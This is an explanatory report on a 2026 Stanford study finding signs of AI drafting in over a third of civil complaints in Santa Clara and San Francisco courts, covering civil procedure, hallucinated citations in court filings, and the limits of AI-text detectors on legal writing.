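# AI-drafted civil lawsuits in Santa Clara and San Francisco: the 2026 Stanford study and the evidence around it

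## The Stanford finding and the courts it concerns

On 19 November 2026, Stanford University researchers reported that more than a third of the civil lawsuits filed that year in California's Santa Clara and San Francisco counties show signs of AI-assisted drafting. The figure excludes debt collection cases. AI-assisted drafting means that a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, produced or reworked any of the text.

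The paper, *Detection Objection*, comes from the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) and the university's Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab). Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor and RegLab's faculty director, co-wrote it. In earlier work, Ho and Helena Lyng-Olsen, a former research fellow, found that courts were already using AI for both administrative and judicial tasks, according to The Verge's *All rise for JudgeGPT* (2026). The new paper examines what people file in four state courts. According to Stanford HAI's announcement, *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, the rise in Santa Clara began from near zero in 2022.

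The researchers describe their study as the first attempt to measure AI use in state trial courts, which handle nearly all of the country's cases, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026). Earlier work used federal court filings. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, a commentary on one such study, notes that the study's first recommendation was to repeat the exercise on state court data. This is difficult because the country's roughly 14,000 local court jurisdictions have no standard technology, whereas federal courts share one electronic records system.

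The study reports signs of AI drafting, which is a weaker claim than AI drafting itself. The researchers inferred from the text of the complaints how people had written them. They compared the complaints with court filings in which judges had caught references to decisions that do not exist, an error typical of language models and known as hallucination. They report the share of complaints "more similar to the hallucinated filings than to those written before ChatGPT", as Stanford HAI put it. That share could include a complaint by a lawyer whose own style happens to resemble a chatbot's, and miss one by a plaintiff who thoroughly rewrote a chatbot's draft. Detectors, the programs that score text for this kind of resemblance, also perform poorly on legal prose, and their results vary widely with the settings. The researchers call their estimates conservative. The full headline of their announcement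 adds that proving the flood "is another matter", a caution missing from KQED's headline.

The figure also describes complaints as a group and does not measure how much of any one complaint came from a model. A complaint that a chatbot wrote from start to finish and one in which it reworked a few pages might both count. The figure does not measure the complaints' quality either. Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026) quotes Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at HAI who took no part in the study, as saying that using AI to draft a document implies nothing about its quality.

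### What a complaint is and what follows it

In a civil case, one person, business or public body sues another, typically for money. The dispute may concern a contract, damaged property, an injury, a debt or a job. Some plaintiffs want something other than money, such as an injunction, which is a court order to do something or stop doing it.

A civil case opens with a complaint, in which the plaintiff, the party who sues, states what happened, why the law makes the defendant responsible, and what the court should do about it. California Courts' *1. Fill out forms to sue someone*, part of the state judiciary's guide for people without lawyers, explains that every complaint must contain at least one "cause of action", or legal ground for the claim. Each cause of action has elements, which the plaintiff must assert at the start and prove later. For breach of contract, the elements are roughly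 that a contract existed, the plaintiff kept to it or had an excuse not to, the defendant broke it, and the plaintiff suffered a loss as a result. Even a truthful account of a builder's bad work can fail as a complaint if it omits one of these elements.

California supplies free forms for some common disputes, including personal injury, property damage and breach of contract. In other cases, the plaintiff may have to write the document from scratch. There are no forms for injunctions or requests for a ruling on the parties' rights, and California Courts' *Civil cases in California* advises anyone who wants to bring such a case to talk to a lawyer. A chatbot probably helps most when the plaintiff has no form to fill in and must write continuous legal prose.

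The plaintiff files the complaint, a summons and a cover sheet with the court clerk and pays a fee. The clerk stamps the papers and keeps the originals. Someone then delivers copies to the defendant, which is called service. The defendant usually has 30 days from service to respond, according to California Courts' *2. Wait to see if the other side responds*. If the defendant doesn't respond, the plaintiff can ask the court for a default, which ends the defendant's chance to reply, and then for a default judgment, which decides the case without the defendant's side of the story.

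A defendant who wants to fight the case can file an answer, which responds to the claims and moves the case forward. The defendant can also file a demurrer, arguing that the claim would fail in law even if every fact alleged in it were true. Another option is a cross-complaint, in which the defendant sues someone else over the matter, possibly the plaintiff, who then has 30 days to respond.

If the complaint survives, the two sides demand information and evidence from each other in a stage called discovery, which is usually the longest part of the case. A judge generally checks on progress four to six months after filing. Many cases settle before trial, according to California Courts' *Steps to sue someone*. Cases that go to trial can easily last a year or more, and a plaintiff who wins may still have to collect the money without the court's help. The Stanford figure concerns how people write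 the complaint, which is the first of many documents, and a plaintiff with a well-drafted complaint must still meet the deadlines that follow.

### Superior courts and federal district courts

Each US state has its own court system, separate from the federal one. California's trial courts are called superior courts, and each county has one, including the Stanford study's two main counties. They hear almost every kind of case. Stanford Law School's *Leveraging Technology to Improve Access to LA Courts* lists civil, criminal, family and juvenile matters among the work of the Los Angeles superior court, the state's largest, which serves about 10 million residents.

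The federal trial court, called the district court, hears a much narrower range of civil cases. They are mostly cases that arise under federal law or the Constitution, cases in which the United States is a party, and disputes between citizens of different states over more than $75,000. Santa Clara and San Francisco are both in the Northern District of California. A San Jose tenant who wants a deposit back from a local landlord will sue in the superior court, while an immigrant who wants to force a federal agency to decide a long-delayed application will go to the district court. Because the plaintiffs and their grievances differ, results from one system may not apply to the other.

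Filing fees are similar. California classes civil cases as "limited" if they involve $35,000 or less and "unlimited" if they involve more. For claims of $12,500 or less, an individual may be able to use small claims court, which is quicker, simpler and cheaper. The Superior Court of California's *Statewide Civil Fee Schedule* (2026) sets the fee for an unlimited complaint at $435, and the July 2026 edition lists a fee of $225 for a claim of up to $10,000. Defendants pay the same amounts to file an answer. San Francisco charges slightly more than most counties, according to California Courts' *File the Summons and Complaint forms*, and people on public benefits or low incomes can ask the court to waive the fee. Filing a federal civil case cost $405 in mid-2026 ($350 plus a $55 administrative fee), whatever the sum in dispute, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of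 Iowa's *Fee Schedule*. AI doesn't reduce any of these fees, so if it lowers the cost of suing, it does so by making the papers cheaper to prepare.

State courts receive far more civil cases than federal courts. They took in 12.5 million in 2023, up from 11.3 million in 2022, according to National Center for State Courts figures cited in Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts*. Diane Robinson, a researcher at the center, said court administrators did not know for certain whether generative AI was adding to the number. *Pro Se Automation*, a study of administrative records, counts roughly 4.6 million federal civil cases over the fiscal years 2005 to 2026, excluding suits by prisoners. That is a little over 200,000 a year, so state courts receive about sixty civil cases for each federal case in the study's count. A change in drafting habits that looks modest in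 federal data could therefore produce a very large number of documents if it also spread to state courts.

### Going to court without a lawyer

A self-represented litigant brings or defends a case without a lawyer. American courts also use the Latin phrase "pro se", meaning "for oneself". About 20 million civil cases begin in the United States each year, and 75% of them involve at least one party without a lawyer, according to Stanford HAI's *Harnessing AI to Improve Access to Justice in Civil Courts* (2025). The 20 million is well above the National Center's count, probably because the two totals define "civil" differently, for instance in how they treat family cases.

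The 75% figure is the share of cases in which at least one side lacks a lawyer, not the share of complaints filed by people without lawyers. Many of these cases are evictions, debt claims and foreclosures, where the person without a lawyer is typically the defendant. When a bank sues over an unpaid credit card, for example, the bank has a lawyer, but the cardholder usually does not and often never responds. The Stanford researchers examined complaints, which plaintiffs write, and their main figure excludes debt collection.

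Cost is the most obvious reason people go without a lawyer. The constitutional right to a free lawyer covers people accused of crimes but not most civil disputes. A lawyer's bill may use up everything won on a claim worth a few thousand dollars, and lawyers who work for a share of the winnings have little reason to take a case that small. David Engstrom, a Stanford law professor who studies access to the courts, also points to the time a case takes, the confusing process and the difficulty of finding help online. The Boston Bar Association's *Expanding Access to Justice with Online Tools* observes that most people with a civil legal problem never approach a lawyer and try to solve it themselves.

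Courts make little allowance for people who represent themselves. Sacramento Superior Court's *Responding to a Complaint* warns that they must follow all the rules of civil litigation and are entitled to "the same, but no greater, consideration" than anyone else. Even a small mistake can lose them the case, and sometimes they must also pay the other side's legal costs. California law forbids court clerks from giving legal assistance. Santa Clara County Superior Court's *Local Court Fees* refers people with questions about completing a form to an attorney, though many of them don't have one.

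Stanford Law School's *Justice for All* gives an example from Los Angeles. A tenant's ceiling collapsed, so he moved out and stopped paying rent. His landlord sued. The tenant may have had a decent defense, but he missed the deadline to answer the lawsuit, which was buried in the fine print.

A general-purpose chatbot fills some of this gap at little or no cost. A person can describe a dispute in everyday language and ask which legal claims might fit. The chatbot can list the elements of each claim, ask for missing dates and names, and put the answers into numbered paragraphs under the headings courts expect. It can also explain a demurrer the person receives. Ho told reporters that many self-represented litigants use AI instead of searching the internet or going to a library, and that it could improve their complaints compared with having hardly any access to legal knowledge.

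Some people combine a chatbot with a small amount of professional help. *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (MIT Technology Review, 2026) describes a December 2024 Reddit post that explained to immigration applicants how to sue the federal government over delays. The steps were to have Microsoft Copilot draft a request for a writ of mandamus, a court order that compels an official to carry out a duty, then pay a lawyer $150 to polish the draft, and file it in federal court in Vermont. Such a filing may still reach the court as self-represented. Court records that sort cases into "represented" and "self-represented" would not show this mix of AI and legal help.

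The same tools can invent a court decision or build a confident argument on a claim that does not fit the facts, and a person without legal training would have trouble noticing. Engstrom has warned that errors and bias in AI do the most harm to low-income Americans, and he would prefer that courts provide their own tools. His team has been developing two with the Los Angeles Superior Court: an automated check for legal errors before the court enters a default judgment, and a referral tool that directs people to suitable help. Stanford University's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* (2026) describes plans to test error checks, referrals and redesigned notices in real eviction cases, a step that was not required of the commercial chatbots people use to draft lawsuits.

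## Court decisions that record invented citations

Before researchers ran detectors over thousands of complaints, the evidence of AI in court filings came from individual cases. Someone could not find a decision that a filing relied on, and the judge then wrote about it. Such rulings are still the strongest evidence that a particular person used AI, but they are much weaker evidence of how many people do.

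### How a model comes to invent a decision

American courts generally follow earlier decisions, so litigants cite them to support their arguments. Citations follow a fixed format. For example, "925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019)" points to page 1339 of volume 925 of the Federal Reporter, third series, where a 2019 decision of the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit should begin.

A language model writes by repeatedly picking a likely next fragment of text, based on the text so far. A famous case's citation appears many times in the model's training text, so the likely fragments form the right citation. An obscure point of law may have no such citation, but the model can still write one in the same format, with party names that suit the dispute, a real case reporter, and a plausible volume and page number. Unless the developer has connected the model to a legal database, no step checks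 whether the decision exists.

Invented citations can look entirely normal. Cronkite News (2025) describes a brief, or written argument, in an appeal over a denied Social Security claim. Three of the cases it cited did not exist, though they had case numbers and the initials of real federal judges in Arizona. The judge found problems with 12 of the brief's 19 citations. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) notes that models are often unreliable at recognizing these failures, so asking the chatbot whether a case is real is a weak safeguard.

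*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that hallucination is likely when a user supplies few facts and the model answers anyway. People without legal training may make this worse by describing their claims in everyday terms or starting from a popular misconception, which the model then builds on. The paper presents this last point as a plausible assumption and does not measure the effect.

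In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) of Princeton measured how often ChatGPT invents citations. They gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight generations of the free version and checked more than 8,000 citations. Early GPT-3.5 models invented around 25% of them, and the best GPT-4o model of mid-2024 invented only 1.23%. The rate then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, from late 2025, the newest model tested, though later models may well do better.

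Legal research tools that search a database before answering also hallucinate. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites an earlier evaluation in which such tools did so on 17% to 33% of queries.

### *Mata v. Avianca* and how fakes come to light

The first prominent case was *Mata v. Avianca*, in the federal district court in Manhattan. Roberto Mata had sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart struck his knee during a flight. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit because he had filed it too late. On 1 March 2023, Mata's lawyers answered with a filing that cited several decisions in his favor, some of which ChatGPT had made up.

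According to Judge P. Kevin Castel's 2023 decision in *Mata v. Avianca*, Avianca's lawyers told the court two weeks after the filing that they could not find most of the cited cases. Castel searched for the cases himself and could not find several of them. In April he ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies, and they submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had also generated. The clerk of the Eleventh Circuit then confirmed that one of the cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, was not a decision of that court.

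The fake opinion named three real judges, though one of them sits on a different appeals court. It referred to Susan Varghese's claim over a man's death, then described Anish Varghese's claims over an airline's refusal to let him board. Its docket number and Federal Reporter citation belonged to other cases, and some of the decisions it cited did not exist either. Steven Schwartz, the lawyer who had done the research, testified that he had looked for the full opinion but could not find it. He had assumed that ChatGPT could not fabricate a case. Judge Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm, finding that the lawyers had acted in bad faith by standing by the cases after he questioned them.

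Castel attached the fake opinion to his order as a warning. Westlaw and Lexis, the main commercial databases of American law, at first imported its text and added links to its citations, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Within days they replaced the text with an image.

Checking a citation usually starts with looking it up. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes a free tool on CourtListener, a public archive of court records, that opens the case a citation refers to. The citation is suspect if the tool finds nothing or opens a different case. However, free archives have gaps, and Liu and colleagues found 132 correct citations in their test material for which CourtListener returned nothing. A careful checker therefore also searches a commercial database, and a judge can demand a copy from the person who cited the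 case.

Looking up a citation will not catch every error, because a filing may cite a real case but give an invented quotation, the wrong page number, or a legal rule the case does not support. Someone has to read the decision to notice these errors. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, observed that false quotes and false statements of law had become a common form of the problem (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*).

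Opponents often find the errors, but not always. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California case, the opposing lawyers learned of the fabricated citations only after the court demanded an explanation, according to UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify*.

### Charlotin's database

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher who teaches at the business school HEC Paris, keeps the best-known list of these rulings. He started it in April 2025 after noticing how little data there was on hallucinations in law (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). He finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction.

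*AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database, covers decisions in which a court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that a party had relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation is normally not enough, but Charlotin includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged and never confirmed, which he calls a judgment call. Most entries involve fake citations, though other invented content also counts. He says the database does not track all fake citations or all use of AI in court filings.

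The list grew quickly. It held 129 cases from 12 countries around the end of May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*. By late December it held 712, about 90% of them decided that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Kaste's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) reported more than 1,200 in early April 2026, about 800 of them from US courts. Robert gave a total of 2,334 on 23 November 2026.

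In June 2026, about 60% of the US cases in the database involved self-represented litigants and 40% involved lawyers, according to UNC Law Library. Hicks counts more than 800 cases worldwide involving licensed lawyers, who have a professional duty to check what they file.

### Which lawyers submit them

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Riana Pfefferkorn, the Stanford policy fellow quoted earlier, used the database to find out which lawyers make this mistake. She downloaded the US entries on 9 October 2025, kept those that involved lawyers or paralegals, and removed a duplicate and two misclassified cases, which left 114. The court orders ran from June 2023 to early October 2025. She read each order, or the case record where necessary, to identify the lawyer, the firm and the side.

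Plaintiffs' lawyers were responsible in 64 cases (56%) and defendants' lawyers in 35 (31%). The other 15, such as bankruptcy and family cases, did not fit either category. Some cases involved more than one firm, so she counted 129 firms and government offices. Of these, 65 were lawyers practicing alone and 51 were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers, which together made up 90% of the total. Only two firms had more than 1,000 lawyers.

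Only 34 of the 114 cases identified the AI tool. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of them, Westlaw's AI tools in six and Anthropic's Claude in five, and some cases named several tools. Five lawyers appeared in more than one case, including a family lawyer whom courts criticized in four cases within 30 days.

The analysis gives no baseline for the small-firm figure. Pfefferkorn describes the American legal profession as dominated by small and solo practices, so they would make up much of the list even if lawyers everywhere were equally careless. Large firms also tend to have paid databases and junior staff to check citations, so their lawyers could use AI just as often but file fewer invented citations. The plaintiffs' larger share is also hard to interpret, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings each side submitted without such errors.

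Pfefferkorn left out 160 US cases in which the person at fault had no lawyer. These made up 58% of the combined total, close to the share in June 2026. She called it a scandal that AI tools had failed so many people without lawyers.

### What the cases prove about AI use

In an individual case, a citation to a decision that no court ever issued is very strong evidence that a language model was involved, especially if the filing describes the decision in detail and quotes from it. People did occasionally make up citations before such models existed. Liu and colleagues point to an example from 2009 but describe it as rare. Ordinary slips were more common, and Liu and colleagues' checking software found more than ten human errors in appeal briefs from before the chatbot era. Their summary, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, gives the example of a brief that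 cited volume 216 instead of 276. A wrong digit is therefore weak evidence of AI use.

Many filers admit what happened, but some don't. An Omaha lawyer told Nebraska's supreme court that he had uploaded a working draft by mistake and had not used AI. The justices did not believe him and referred him for discipline, Kaste reports.

Even when a filer admits using AI, the admission may cover only part of the document. An invented citation shows that a model supplied the citation, but the filer may have written the text around it. In *Mata*, Schwartz used ChatGPT for research, but Castel found that Schwartz had written the filing himself.

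### Why the count does not measure how common AI is

A case enters the database only if a model makes an error, the filer misses it, someone else notices, a judge writes about it, and Charlotin finds the ruling. The database therefore omits people who check every citation a chatbot gives them and people whose AI-written complaints cite no cases. Arguments over earlier decisions usually come after the complaint, in briefs like the one in *Mata*.

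Because of these filters, documented cases are few compared with the number of lawsuits. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, from a company that sells software to law firms, compared about 955 documented US cases with roughly 40 million US cases filed since the start of 2023, or about one in 41,000. The Stanford study estimates that more than a third of 2026 complaints were drafted with AI. Both figures can be right, because Clio's includes only filings with errors that a court wrote about. Charlotin told Robert that he did not think there were "that many cases, all things considered".

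The database's counts also depend on how visible a court's decisions are. In June 2026 it held about 720 federal cases and 340 state cases, according to UNC Law Library, even though state courts receive far more civil cases than federal courts. The lower state count doesn't show that AI is rare in state courts. Federal records are easier to search, and a state trial judge may deal with an invented citation in a brief order or from the bench, where researchers are unlikely to find it.

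Growth in the count is just as hard to interpret. More people were probably using AI in 2025, but opponents and judges were also learning to look for fake citations, and publicity for the database probably brought in more referrals. Opponents had a financial reason to look, since courts had begun to make offenders pay for the time spent exposing the fakes. In one Illinois case, a firm and one of its partners had to pay the other side's lawyers $59,500, according to Bloomberg Government.

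The number of cases began to fall in 2026. Robert counts 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models. That may be right, although Liu and colleagues found no steady improvement in the free models they tested up to late 2025.

Some of the decline may also come from delays in finding cases. Subtracting the four quarterly figures from the total of 2,334 leaves 944 cases from before 2026, but the database held only 712 at the end of December 2025. If the quarterly figures go by decision date, Charlotin has since added about 230 older cases, roughly a quarter of the pre-2026 total. Late additions on a similar scale could erase the drop between the second and third quarters. A shift from fake cases to false quotations, which are harder to spot, would also lower the count even if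 AI use did not fall.

### Filings with a known origin

The same rulings are much more useful for testing detectors, because a test needs documents whose origin is already known. Researchers can generate such documents with a chatbot, but these may differ from what litigants file after adding their own facts, cutting passages and pasting in other text. The filings behind Charlotin's database come from real disputes, and the evidence of AI use in them does not depend on a detector's score. The Stanford HAI team therefore paired them with control filings to calibrate its detectors.

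## Why AI-text detectors give unstable results on legal writing

When the Stanford researchers ran an AI-text detector on one set of 2026 Santa Clara complaints, it flagged from 10% to 98% of them as AI-written, depending only on the detector's settings. Stanford HAI called the result a cautionary tale for AI detection in any specialized field. Settings can matter this much because a detector produces a score, and people decide how to turn that score into a verdict.

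### From labeled texts to a score

Most current detectors are language models that developers have retrained to classify text. The developers collect human-written texts, usually from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and have language models write a counterpart to each one. They label every text as human or AI and adjust the detector until its output separates the two groups. The detector learns whatever patterns happen to distinguish the groups, so its performance depends heavily on the training texts.

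Matching AI-written texts to the human ones matters because a detector trained on human restaurant reviews and AI-written essays might only learn to tell reviews from essays. Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, call the matched texts "synthetic mirrors". They also looked for human texts that their detector wrongly flagged as AI-written and used them for further training.

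A trained detector gives text a score, usually between 0 and 1. It typically splits a long document into overlapping passages, scores each one, and combines the scores. The commercial detector Pangram does this with documents of more than 400 words, according to *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026), a study that applied it to financial analysts' reports. Most complaints written from scratch are longer than that, so their overall score depends partly on where the detector splits the text and how it combines the passage scores.

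The last step is to choose a threshold, the score above which a text counts as AI-written. The false-positive rate is the share of human-written texts that score above it. A higher threshold lowers this rate but misses more AI-written texts. If human and AI scores overlap, no threshold avoids both kinds of error.

A common way to choose a detector's threshold is to score texts known to be written by people and set the threshold so that, say, only one in 1,000 exceeds it. This works if those texts resemble the ones the user wants to judge. A threshold chosen with news articles may wrongly flag far more than one in 1,000 human-written complaints, or miss most chatbot-written complaints.

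### Pangram and EditLens

One of the two detectors the Stanford team names is Pangram, sold by Pangram Labs. Its early versions mainly sorted text into human and AI, and gave almost every text a score close to 0 or 1. Since version 3.0, it has also graded mixed text. Pangram Labs' *Pangram 3.1* (2026) lists four labels for each window of text: human-written, lightly AI-assisted, moderately AI-assisted and AI-generated.

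The other detector, EditLens, estimates how much a language model has changed a person's text. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) cites an OpenAI study in which about two-thirds of writing requests to ChatGPT asked it to modify the user's own text. A plaintiff who writes an account of a dispute and asks a chatbot to make it sound more professional is making the same kind of request. If the chatbot rephrases every sentence, no one can separate the human sentences from the AI ones.

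To train EditLens, the team had language models edit human texts, using a collection of 303 instructions that ranged from fixing mistakes to rewriting heavily. They then measured how far each edited version had moved from its original. One of their measures turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compares the two lists:

change = 1 − cosine similarity (original, edited version)

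The result is 0 if the model changed nothing and rises as the edited text departs from the original. EditLens was trained to predict this number from the edited version alone, because someone checking a document rarely has the original. A score of 0.4 therefore estimates how heavily a model reworked the text. It doesn't mean there is a 40% chance of AI use or that a model wrote 40% of the words.

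The measure matched human judgment moderately well. Three people with long experience of AI text compared pairs of edited versions and picked the one with more AI editing. Their agreement with the measure was 0.67, where 1 is perfect. In a separate test with the writing assistant Grammarly, EditLens scores were lowest when Grammarly was told to fix any mistakes and highest when it was asked to summarize or add detail.

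The two detectors are closely related. Three of the four people who wrote the EditLens paper worked at Pangram Labs, and Pangram has used the EditLens technology since version 3.0. Agreement between the two on a complaint is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated detectors.

### How the settings change a verdict

Suppose a complaint has ten windows of equal length, and a detector labels two of them AI-generated, five AI-assisted and three human. The complaint is 70% AI if the AI-assisted windows count fully, 45% if they count as half, and 20% if they don't count at all. A rule that flags any complaint more than half AI would flag this one only under the first method. If nearly all complaints in a county looked like this, the choice of method could move the reported share of flagged complaints from almost none to almost all.

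Researchers treat "mixed" verdicts differently. Epoch AI, a research group that tested three commercial detectors, counted a "mixed" verdict on AI text as a miss. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) kept "mixed" as a separate category for most purposes but counted it as AI when comparing Pangram with GPTZero, a rival detector. The comparison used 500 articles that Pangram had labeled as AI and 500 that it had labeled as human. The two detectors agreed on 88.2% of them, but GPTZero labeled 108 of Pangram's 500 AI articles as human. The sample left out articles that Pangram had labeled as mixed, where I would expect more disagreement.

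The threshold matters just as much. For EditLens, Thai and colleagues found that the best threshold was 0.039 for separating untouched human text from anything a model had edited or written, and 0.960 for separating fully AI-generated text from everything else. A complaint that scores 0.5 would count as AI-edited or AI-written under the first threshold, but not as fully AI-generated under the second. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) used other thresholds for a version of EditLens built on Meta's Llama model, and Masrour, Spero and colleagues give a third set for Pangram in *Pangram 3.3* (2026).

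| Detector | Some AI involvement above | AI-generated above |
|---|---|---|
| EditLens, main version (Thai and colleagues) | 0.039 | 0.960 |
| EditLens, Llama version (*AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*) | 0.16 | 0.63 |
| Pangram 3.3 (Masrour and colleagues) | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The three scales are not interchangeable, and a scale can change between versions of one product. Pangram Labs rescaled its scores in version 3.3, so a threshold a researcher chose for version 3.2 might classify the same complaints differently in the newer version. Two days after the release, the company also changed how the program divides documents longer than 450 words.

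Stanford HAI's announcement does not identify the detector or the settings behind the 10% and the 98%. Simple arithmetic still gives an idea of how wrong both ends must be. If p is the true share of AI-written complaints, d the share of those that the detector catches, and f its false-positive rate, then

share flagged = p × d + (1 − p) × f

If 35 of every 100 complaints are AI-written, in line with the study's estimate of more than a third, a detector that flags 98 must flag at least 63 of the 65 that show no signs of AI, a false-positive rate of about 97%. At the setting that flags only 10, it catches at most 10 of the 35 AI-written complaints, or 29%. The higher result may look somewhat less absurd if many of the 65 had light AI edits that the study's conservative estimate leaves out. Someone who saw only one of the two results could have reported that AI was rare in Santa Clara's courts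 or that almost everyone used it, depending on the setting.

### Why complaints are hard to classify

AI-text detectors depend on writers having choices about wording. A person can describe a leaking roof in an email in many ways, but a complaint for breach of contract must cover the same elements as every other such complaint, often in set phrases. Stanford HAI points to this narrower vocabulary and to repeated boilerplate, which give a detector less evidence. A lawyer might paste in a jurisdiction paragraph from a 2015 template, and a chatbot trained on thousands of similar filings might write nearly the same paragraph.

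Boilerplate could cause errors in either direction. If stock legal phrases appeared mostly in human documents in a detector's training data, the detector may pass a complaint that a chatbot wrote. A detector that associates formulaic prose with AI may instead flag a lawyer's template. Masrour and colleagues warn of this second problem, listing templated writing, reference sections and bullet-point lists among the kinds of text in which Pangram 3.3 is more prone to false positives. Complaints often combine stock paragraphs with citations and numbered allegations.

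Stanford HAI's other explanation is that commercial detectors may have had no legal writing in their training data. EditLens's published sources of human text are product and business reviews, short fiction, educational web pages and news. When Thai and colleagues tested it on one kind of writing outside those sources, emails from the energy company Enron, its score for sorting texts into human, AI-edited and AI-generated fell from 0.904 to 0.866, where 1 is perfect. The drop is modest, but office emails are probably much closer to ordinary prose than legal complaints are.

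Masrour and colleagues report Pangram 3.3's false-positive rates for twelve collections of human text, including recipes, film scripts and biomedical papers, but none of court filings. The rates are all low, but the rate for poetry (0.49%) is about fifty times the rate for biomedical papers (0.01%). Georgetown Law objected that a study of federal filings relied on Pangram but cited an accuracy test that did not include legal text.

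### A comparison with mathematics

Mathematical papers offer a useful comparison because they also follow tight conventions. In *SnapJudge* (2026), Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra took proofs and ordinary paragraphs from papers that predate ChatGPT. They removed one passage at a time, gave a language model the rest of the paper, and asked it to write the missing passage in the same style. This produced pairs of human and AI passages with the same purpose and surroundings.

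The table shows the share of AI passages that each detector caught when the text came from a PDF. Five of the most capable commercial models wrote the passages. The researchers set the threshold for a false-positive rate of 0.1%, except in the row for Pangram's own labels.

| Detector | Ordinary paragraphs | Proofs |
|---|---|---|
| EditLens, Llama version | 24.5% | 0.0% |
| Pangram 4, its own labels | 69.4% | 32.4% |
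| Pangram 4, new threshold | 87.1% | 65.6% |
| Detector trained on mathematical text | 92.0% | 87.7% |

Pangram 4 caught twice as many AI proofs after the researchers changed only its threshold. Its scores already separated many of the human and AI proofs, but the original threshold was wrong for this kind of text. A detector trained on mathematics caught most of the rest, so the AI proofs did contain recognizable patterns. Pangram's new threshold is somewhat uncertain because Huang and colleagues set it using only 3,000 human passages, and a false-positive rate of 0.1% is just three of them.

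Detectors may well behave the same way on legal writing. Stanford HAI reports that Pangram and EditLens either failed to detect AI in the filings with hallucinated citations or needed extensive tuning. However, the figures for mathematics can't be used for law. A complaint is mostly sentences, so it is probably closer to the ordinary paragraphs than to the proofs. The main failure in mathematics was missed AI text, whereas the 98% result in Santa Clara suggests a huge number of false positives under at least one setting.

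### Scanned and converted documents

Court filings usually circulate as PDFs, and some are scans of paper. Software has to extract the text before a detector can score it, which for a scan means recognizing the characters in an image. Extraction can leave line numbers, clerk's stamps and page footers in the middle of sentences. Masrour and colleagues recommend removing headers and footers and using a word-processor file instead of a PDF where possible. The documentation for the later Pangram 4.1 also warns about PDF extraction, according to *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026).

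Character recognition made little difference for ordinary paragraphs in Huang and colleagues' tests. Pangram 4 caught 69.4% of the AI passages when the software read the text directly from the PDF, and 66.0% after character recognition. For proofs, the rate fell from 32.4% to 25.0%. The test pages were clean and computer-generated, so detection would probably be worse on a crooked scan of a stamped complaint.

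Scanning may be worse for detectors that rely on formatting. In *SurfacePrint*, Zhang, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026) built a detector that uses only features such as punctuation, spacing and formatting marks. Given a random AI text and a random human text, it ranked the AI text as more AI-like about 98% of the time. Removing all spaces and line breaks lowered that to about 89%. They did not test scans, but character recognition can turn a long dash into a hyphen or lose the original spacing. When a plaintiff copies a chatbot's answer into a court form, the text may lose much of its formatting even before it is scanned.

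The Stanford researchers expect detection to become harder as developers train models to imitate human writing, KQED reports. Zhang and colleagues' results partly support this. On the three newest models they tested, a rival method based on wording ranked texts correctly 85% to 92% of the time, while their formatting detector was correct at least 99% of the time. If formatting becomes the better clue, researchers who work from scans will have less of that evidence to use.

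### Where detectors do well

The best current detectors very rarely flag ordinary human prose as AI-written. *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) gives a false-positive rate of 0.0041%, or about four in 100,000 human texts, and a miss rate of about one in 300 AI texts. These are Pangram's own figures, but other tests support the same conclusion.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 web pages from a control period, when AI-written pages should have been rare. Pangram 4 flagged two. A freely available detector flagged 1,593 of the same pages, or about 8%, and neither of Pangram's two was among them. False-positive rates therefore depend on the detector, and a study that replaced Pangram 4 with the free one could mistake many human-written pages for AI text.

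In *IdeaLens*, Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested Pangram 4 on 10,000 web documents from before ChatGPT, and it flagged none. Across 19 sets of texts that were either fully human or fully AI, it caught 97.3% of the AI texts with a false-positive rate of 0.3%. A version of EditLens caught 81.8% with a false-positive rate of 0.2%. Pangram Labs gave the team research credits, and one team member also worked on the Pangram 4 report. Even so, a clear AI verdict from Pangram 4 on a blog post or news article is strong evidence that AI wrote it.

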